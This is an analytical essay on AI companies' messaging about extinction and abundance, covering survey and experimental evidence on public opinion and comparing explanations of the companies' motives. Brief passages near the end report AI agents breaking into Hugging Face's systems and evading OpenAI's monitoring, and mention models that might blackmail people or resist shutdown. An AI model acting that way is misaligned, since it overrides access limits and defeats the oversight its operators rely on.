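A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average even if no headline had an effect. They therefore adjusted the p-values upwards.

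The extinction headlines made extinction seem more plausible, but only by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. One result in the second experiment supports the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. But the difference disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as the one in the second experiment.

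People were also already more worried about present harms than about extinction. In the third experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and thought those harms were more likely.

The experiment has several limits. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has been hearing about extinction for years. The comparison group read nothing, so some of the changes may come from reading any news about AI. Hoes and Gilardi also measured what ordinary people think, while the House of Lords was worried about policymakers. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong for the claim about policymakers, which the study didn't test. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of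 long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

A message can also change what people believe without getting them to do anything. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction campaigns haven't produced lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. In their message tests, they found warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health more promising. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI or run campaigns for others, so they know the subject but also have a professional interest in the advice. Coxon's post reached a far larger audience the following year, but viewing a post takes much less effort than joining a campaign.

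### Promises of abundance, and who makes them

Hoes and Gilardi's article gives no effect sizes for the headlines about benefits, so it can't show whether promises of abundance reassure anyone. Polls offer indirect evidence. Americans seem open to the medical promises, judging by the CBS survey, but not to the promise of shared wealth. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that no more than a quarter of people in any of the 37 countries surveyed that year thought AI would reduce economic inequality. In 29 countries the figure was below 10%. Altman and Elon Musk have been describing ways to share the wealth for years, but few people appear to expect it to happen.

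All the headlines in the experiment also looked like newspaper reports, so participants weren't judging a company's word. It's unclear whether they would have believed a company more. A chief executive who says his product could kill people is speaking against his apparent interest, which usually makes a statement more credible. But listeners who think fear helps sell the product won't see the warning as against his interest. Researchers could test this by showing several groups the same sentence, attributed to an AI executive, a professor or a government agency depending on the group.

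In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about human survival. Because these figures add up to 147%, at least 47% of Americans held both views. They may have believed the companies' warnings and blamed the people giving them, or their worries may have come from somewhere else.

### AI in people's own words

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He didn't mention Amodei or Altman, but when he talked about machines killing people, he referred to the 1984 film *The Terminator* and said that "people relate to that".

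In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) did a much larger study of how people talk about AI. They analysed about 370,000 English-language newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, using software that groups words by the contexts they appear in. In 2021 and 2023, they also held 57 interviews with 44 people who work in AI. The interviews reflect the views of professionals rather than the general public, and the articles and posts end in mid-2024.

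They found many topics, including robot vacuum cleaners, surgery, bias, job replacement and extinction. On Twitter, the words closest to the centre of the extinction topic were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". People evidently discussed utopia and destruction in the same conversations long before Anthropic included both in a prospectus.

In the interviews, people who discussed the morality of AI usually stressed either its benefits or its risks, not both. One of them, Sergio, described his reaction to words like "catastrophic": "I switch off completely." Anthis and colleagues suggest that complicated messages lose parts as they spread. If someone says that superintelligence is coming and so governments must regulate it strictly, investors may hear only that it is coming. A sincere warning could then speed up the race it was meant to slow. They offer this as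 a plausible mechanism and don't claim to have measured it.

### Other causes moving at the same time

To show that company messages changed public opinion, a researcher would need to estimate what people would have thought without them. That is very hard because several other things changed in the same years.

In around half of the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses. News coverage might have worried them, or worried people might read more about AI. Party politics also matters. In the US, concern rose by 10 points among Democrats between 2023 and 2026 and fell by 10 among Republicans. Both groups could hear the same executives, so a general reaction to them can't explain the opposite shifts. A more likely reason is that a Republican president championed AI, though Pew's figures don't establish this.

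Young Americans use chatbots heavily and have become some of their harshest critics. They are also looking for entry-level work while employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI is lagging. A graduate who can't find a job has reason to worry even without Amodei's forecast, but the forecast may lead her to blame AI. The CBS survey also found that more workers expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. Their pessimism about the job market can't come only from their own experience of AI at work.

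In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) reports that 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. People can object to higher electricity costs without having a view on superintelligence.

The experiments avoid this problem by assigning headlines at random, but they measure only the effect of a brief exposure. Although the polls cover years of real messages, they can't separate the effect of those messages from other influences on opinion. Together, the experiments and polls suggest that extinction warnings can make extinction seem somewhat more plausible, but they don't show how much of the public's hostility the companies caused.

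### Alarming the customers

Some people in the AI industry think they caused much of the public's hostility toward AI. Sam Altman said in April 2026 that "doomerism" hadn't helped, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. He had contributed to it himself. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* recalls that in 2015 he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2023 he described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". The Capital Brief article argues that founders who said such things shouldn't be baffled when the public believes them.

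The criticism of the founders' surprise is fair, but it overstates how much their words influenced the public. People were at least as worried about jobs, misuse and electricity bills as about extinction, and those worries would remain if executives stopped mentioning extinction. Amodei's warnings about unemployment are probably more awkward commercially, because he is telling many customers that the product threatens their salaries.

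Paul Argenti, who studies corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, told Axios that technology people "have never been great communicators". He thought Google and Microsoft had an advantage over the frontier laboratories, and praised an early Google advertisement in which a father writes messages to his daughter. Such advertising presents AI as an ordinary, useful product rather than as a source of catastrophe or abundance.

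So far, hostility has threatened the companies' building plans more obviously than their sales. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast in 2026 while attitudes were souring. But in 2025, 48 data-centre projects worth more than $150 billion were blocked or delayed. In spring 2026, Maine moved towards a statewide ban on data centres, and voters in a Missouri city removed half their council over a $6 billion project. Some customers also keep using AI without liking it. A 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina said she felt she had to learn it to compete for jobs, even where it conflicted with her ethics.

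## Marketing, policy strategy or sincere belief: the motives compared

Some of the industry's own leaders think its warnings have turned the public against AI, yet several companies keep giving them. People have proposed four explanations:

1. The warnings advertise how powerful the product is.
2. They help the company to shape the rules.
3. The speakers believe them.
4. Frontier models cost so much to build that mostly people who believe in enormous stakes end up running the companies.

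All four explanations can be true at once, even of a single essay. But they lead to different predictions about when a company gives warnings, what it sacrifices, whether it tells every audience the same thing, and what its leaders said in private or before they had anything to sell.

### Danger as advertising

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that only a supremely powerful technology could justify the enormous sums AI companies ask investors for. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he writes that people will assume anything capable of ending civilisation can also deal with their email. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but thinks a warning can help sell the product even if the risk is real, whether or not the speaker intends it to.

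The computer scientist Cal Newport is much harsher. In *Dear AI Companies*, he calls the practice "doom trolling" and argues that if the companies believe their products could cause such harm, they should stop immediately and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

Clea Bourne, who studies the promotional industries, connected the public relations profession with "AI's doomsday machine" in her chapter *AI Hype* (2023). Events in 2023 give the marketing explanation some support. Venture funding for AI fell steeply in the first quarter, two open letters warned of disaster in March and May, and technology shares then rallied. But two non-profits organised those letters, and the success of ChatGPT explains the rally more simply.

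Gary Marcus called the June 2026 talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing", but he doesn't think it is all marketing. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejected the idea of extinction by 2030 but liked Jacob Coxon's resignation post for revealing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think.

Admitting a danger can also make the rest of a message more believable. In a Straits Times column, Parmy Olson mentions studies going back to the 1940s which found that acknowledging an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. On this account, a company gains trust for its claims about cures by talking about catastrophe first.

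The companies' paid advertising doesn't fit well with the idea that their warnings of danger are marketing. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If danger were the best way to sell AI to ordinary customers, the commercials would probably feature it. Any advertising value the warnings have is probably greater with investors, governments and large businesses.

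### Why other industries hide their dangers

Tobacco and oil companies spent decades concealing the harm their products did. Defenders of the AI companies argue that danger must therefore be bad for business, and that a company that warns about its own products is probably sincere. Newport's own example, in which Ford publishes a slick report about its trucks bursting into flames, supports this argument. Such a report would be absurd because nobody wants a truck that does that.

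Critics reply that AI companies sell capability, and that a model's dangers are evidence of its capability. Causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette more appealing, but a model that can break into a bank can probably also find the flaws in a customer's software. Likewise, a warning that a model could replace accountants implies that it is fairly good at accounting. In *Las advertencias interesadas de las empresas de IA*, a Spanish version of his Project Syndicate column, Brian Judge made the related point that a company selling software competes for a customer's IT budget, while one selling a replacement for workers competes for the customer's payroll, which is usually much larger.

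This reply is convincing for hacking and jobs, but much less so for loss of control. An arms manufacturer may boast that its missile is deadly, but not that it sometimes turns around. When Anthropic warns that its models might blackmail people or resist shutdown, it describes a defect, much like Ford's burning trucks. Marcus suggested in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?* (2026) that large language models might one day be renamed "Large Liability Modules". He thought poorly controlled agents weakened the case for the companies' valuations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such agents are good publicity.

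### Danger as a way to shape the rules

The usual version of this explanation is regulatory capture, although most of the companies resisted binding rules until 2026. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list other benefits of talking about existential risk: it lets companies appear to welcome regulation while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance, and it helps them recruit. Companies gain these advantages whether or not the risk is real, so the benefits don't show that a company's warning is false.

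The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 prompted newer arguments that the companies were acting in their own interest. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, called the calls "self-serving". According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he thought Chinese and open-source developers were catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a slowdown would protect the leaders. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* allows for some legitimate concern but points out that a slowdown would be convenient when data centres are hard to finance and build. Judge thought existential risk gave the companies an argument to make to creditors, who want to know that the spending can be contained.

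Burry's argument works only if the slowdown also holds back the challengers. Dario Amodei wanted to combine the slowdown with limits on China's access to chips, and those limits could have that effect.

The argument about spending has looked weaker since Anthropic disclosed its contracts for computing power. A slowdown might reduce future orders, but it wouldn't save much money soon.

### Sincere belief

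In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that all the stories about a corporate plot are clearly false. His first argument is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Some people were also willing to lose money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

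These examples show that people can believe in the danger without any commercial reason to, but not that a particular chief executive does. Researchers who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. Alexander also overstates Geoffrey Hinton's independence. He writes that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google until he resigned in 2023.

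A better argument is that most of the technology industry doesn't talk this way. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he wasn't worried about human-level AI arriving soon, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Nvidia profits from almost every company's belief in AI, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, found the idea of AI eliminating half of all jobs "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). If frightening people were an obviously good way to sell AI, all three would have a financial reason to do it.

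Mark Zuckerberg, a competitor of the companies that warn about AI, apparently thought such warnings were bad for business. Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

Sincere belief explains some leaders' statements better than others'. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but by November he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct and that he thought "it's going to be great". He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but he became more optimistic just as OpenAI came to have more to lose from public alarm.

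### Belief selected by capital

The fourth explanation is that fundraising favors people who sincerely hold dramatic beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Someone who thinks AI will decide humanity's future has more reason to ask for $100 billion than someone who thinks it will be a useful office product, and will also appeal more to investors who hope for an enormous return.

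Suppose 1,000 people want to start AI companies and 100 of them believe the stakes are vast. If investors fund 20% of the believers and 1% of the others, they fund 20 believers and 9 others. Believers are then 69% of those funded, though they were 10% of the applicants.

The funded leaders in this invented example are sincere, but outsiders can't learn much about AI from most of them agreeing, because investors picked them partly for their beliefs. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* connects talk of extinction odds with how venture capitalists think. This is plausible because venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and a few to make up for the losses. Someone who thinks that way may be unusually comfortable with a 10% chance of disaster when the possible gain is enormous.

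Selection by investors explains the abundance framing better than the catastrophe framing. Investors have plenty of reason to choose people who believe in AI's vast benefits, but it isn't obvious why they should want people who also believe it could cause extinction. Zuckerberg pays for his AI research from advertising profits and has been dismissive of the danger. Yann LeCun isn't worried about extinction either, and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Recruitment may help explain the catastrophe framing, because in 2015 many of the talented people who thought human-level AI was possible had come to the idea through people who were also worried about it.

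### Early and private statements

What someone said before having a product can't have been an attempt to sell it. Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford when he and four others met on 27 October 2013 to discuss the strategy of MIRI, a non-profit that studied how to make advanced AI safe (MIRI, 2014).

Alexander cites the meeting as evidence that Amodei was discussing the danger years before he had an AI company. MIRI's transcript confirms this, but in it Amodei is often the sceptic. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted researchers to design AI for safety from the ground up. Amodei replied that he was "skeptical" that an AI which used perceptual systems nobody fully understood "would necessarily be dangerous". So the transcript shows that he took the subject seriously when he had nothing to sell, but not that he already held his current views.

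By 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then a non-profit. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) describes him as a researcher concerned about AI risk who believed that the most valuable safety research was also useful for present-day problems. He held that belief before he had a company that sells AI, though it later suited that company. In a podcast interview quoted by Alexander, he worried about an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate. He repeated both points in his September 2026 essay.

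OpenAI's early records are more mixed. In 2017 Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei had hired, proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" race. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman made many of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a non-profit whose employees would get "startup-like compensation" if the project worked, and promised to support regulation. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

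The emails are good evidence that OpenAI's founders discussed danger long before ChatGPT. But Altman was writing to Musk, a billionaire already famous for fearing AI who might fund the project, so he had a reason to sound worried even in private. Another email shows that the founders thought about presentation. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes".

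The email that best supports sincere belief put the company's funding at risk. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk, their main donor, that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over human-level AI. They said OpenAI existed to prevent an AI dictatorship, so it shouldn't create a position that would let him become a dictator. Musk left the board the following February. Sutskever and Brockman also wanted more control for themselves, but they risked losing his funding over a danger OpenAI talked about in public. In private notes from the same year, which the court unsealed in 2026, Brockman asked what would get him to $1 billion. He seems to have cared about both the danger and the money.

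Coxon's resignation post, quoted in Népszava's *Átveheti az internet feletti hatalmat az AI akár 6-12 hónapon belül*, is also some evidence of what leaders now say in private. He claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press but talk about their fears in private. If so, they are understating their fears in public, the opposite of what the advertising explanation predicts. But this is one former employee's account, and he didn't name anyone.

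### The predictions and the record

| | Advertising | Shaping rules | Sincere belief | Selection by capital | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Warnings peak before launches and share sales | Warnings peak while legislators are writing rules | Warnings follow new evidence of danger | Belief is steady, but emphasis varies with the need for money | The 2026 warnings came after accidents, before share sales and during debates about rules |
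| **Cost** | Cheap acts only | Costs that hurt competitors more | Some costs borne alone | Costs that don't threaten funding | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic delayed training alone, after raising $81 billion |
| **Audiences** | Loudest to buyers and investors | Loudest to governments | Much the same to everyone | Same beliefs, different emphasis | Anthropic staff gave odds of extinction, but its prospectus said only that AI "could" pose the risk |
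| **Early and private statements** | Little concern before there is a product | Concern appears along with the prospect of regulation | Concern is already there | Concern and ambition appear together | Amodei discussed the danger in 2013. Altman's 2015 emails combine danger with beating Google |

Timing is the least useful test, because so much happened at once in 2026. The best counterexample to the advertising explanation is from 2024, when Anthropic needed money and Amodei was writing about cures. He published *Machines of Loving Grace*, his most optimistic essay, in October, and Amazon announced a further $4 billion investment in the company the next month.

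Some versions of the advertising explanation also fit any timing. Critics said the companies were exaggerating the danger because they were about to sell shares. Tom's Guide reports that Altman then postponed OpenAI's share sale, saying that the focus on safety made this an "ill-advised moment", and that Burry argued the delay made the technology look even more powerful. If both selling shares and not selling them count as evidence of marketing, neither is strong evidence for it.

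The audience test counts against both simple sincerity and simple advertising. Anthropic was vaguest about extinction in the document written for investors, the people its warnings were meant to impress if they were advertising. Legal caution probably explains much of that vagueness. The early statements fit sincere belief and selection by capital about equally well, since under either explanation the leaders would have been worried before they were rich.

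### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a belief because someone who didn't hold the belief would lose too much by doing it. The more likely a sincere company is to do it than an insincere one, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about the danger. The observer also thinks that 90% of sincere companies would publish a warning, but so would 80% of insincere ones, because warnings are cheap and may help sales. After seeing a warning, the probability that the company is sincere is

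(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53%.

The warning has barely changed the observer's mind. Suppose instead that 60% of sincere companies would voluntarily pause training, but only 20% of insincere ones would. Seeing a company do so would raise the observer's estimate of the probability that it is sincere from 50% to 75%.

The table adds two more cases and a more suspicious observer, who starts at 20%. All the figures are invented.

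| What the company does | Sincere companies that would do it | Insincere companies that would do it | Belief in sincerity, from 50% | Belief in sincerity, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a warning | 90% | 80% | 53% | 22% |
| Pauses without an incident | 60% | 20% | 75% | 43% |
| Pauses after an incident | 90% | 75% | 55% | 23% |
| Has no incident and doesn't pause | 40% | 80% | 33% | 11% |

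Repeating a warning adds little evidence that a company is sincere, because an insincere company willing to publish one warning will probably publish ten. If the warnings were independent evidence, ten of them together would be slightly stronger evidence than an unforced pause.

The third row describes most of the pauses in 2026. OpenAI's August and September pauses and Anthropic's August measures all followed incidents that even an insincere company would have had to deal with. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. It followed bad test results rather than an accident, but releasing the model would also have been commercially risky.

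Anthropic's six-week delay in November comes closest to the second row. But the company had already sold its shares and kept selling its existing models during the delay, so it gave up only the extra revenue from having a better model sooner. Its shares rose that day, but executives could hardly have counted on that, and the signal depends on the cost they expected.

People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up by withholding Claude Mythos Preview. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the commentator Wiblin for estimating that the model could have raised the company's annual revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars. The post suggests that the model may not have been ready and that Anthropic was building excitement before its share sale.

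Later events count against both. The model was ready enough for AISI to test and for dozens of organisations to use. But in the third quarter, after Anthropic had launched a public model of the same class, its revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Revenue for the quarter was about $5.4 billion higher than in the previous one. If the new model caused the whole increase, the nine weeks between the two announcements would have cost Anthropic roughly $3.7 billion in revenue. This estimate is very rough, partly because a government order suspended access to the public model for a time. It suggests a substantial sacrifice, but a company preparing an $81 billion share sale might also have made it for the publicity.

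A sceptic could reasonably raise the insincere figure in the second row from 20% to 40% on these grounds. An observer who started out 50% confident of sincerity would then be 60% confident after the unforced pause, instead of 75%.

### What the two framings share

The catastrophe and abundance framings both assume that AI will be immensely powerful and that someone will build it soon. Companies usually add that they had better be the ones to build it, which Newport calls posing as "reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology". This claim depends on the assumption that someone will build it, because if people could prevent superintelligence, the obvious response to an extinction risk would be to prevent it. If they can't, a worried person may reasonably want a careful developer to get there first.

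The best answer to Newport's claim that a sincere company would stop is that less careful developers would carry on. Altman made this argument about Google in his 2015 email. Anthropic was worried about less careful laboratories, and most American companies now mention China. But even a careless company can use this argument, and acting on it makes the race worse. OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google and Anthropic as a safer rival to OpenAI, so each careful developer added another competitor.

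*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts from outside the AI companies: one by MIRI on extinction, a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate AI, and a statement by DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms. It argues that the extinction and acceleration narratives both present AI's path as predetermined, which leaves governments with few options. The paper overstates this for MIRI, which calls for an international halt and an "off switch" and so must believe that people can still choose. Amodei also treats the speed of progress as a choice when he calls for pacing the frontier, although his company remains at the front.

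### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both framings. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* explains why they expect AI to spread slowly. It treats inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them as separate steps. Factory owners needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals, courts and banks will be slow to hand important decisions to AI for similar reasons.

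Narayanan and Kapoor make a parallel argument about danger. Intelligence alone doesn't give a system power over the world, because people decide what it may access and do. They therefore expect people to control advanced AI with fairly ordinary methods, such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions. On this view, there is no sudden leap to superintelligence that could either kill everyone or end scarcity. If that is right, the executives may be sincere but wrong, and selection by capital would help explain why so many of them made the same mistake.

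The economic evidence from 2026 mostly supports the sceptics. Anthropic's own head of economics found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market, and medicines still have to go through years of trials. Marcus says the "rogue AI" of the summer was "really just bad software", which companies can fix and courts can punish them for.

The strongest objection to relying on slow adoption is that it only protects people from harms that depend on adoption. Hugging Face hadn't given OpenAI's agents access to its systems, but they broke in anyway. Hospitals can take decades to adopt AI, but an attacker needs only one capable model. AISI's tests suggest that Mythos Preview could already attack weakly defended networks by itself.

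AI research may also avoid the usual delays in adoption, because the companies that invent the methods are the first to use them. Anthropic, for example, handed its coding over to AI much faster than most other businesses did. If AI speeds up the development of its successors, cautious customers elsewhere won't slow that down.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI research still needs scarce chips and slow experiments, and that ordinary security measures contained the attacks. Those measures have worked so far, and there have been no mass casualties. But their argument relies heavily on people being able to see what an AI system is doing, and reviewers had found a way for OpenAI's agents to evade the company's monitoring.
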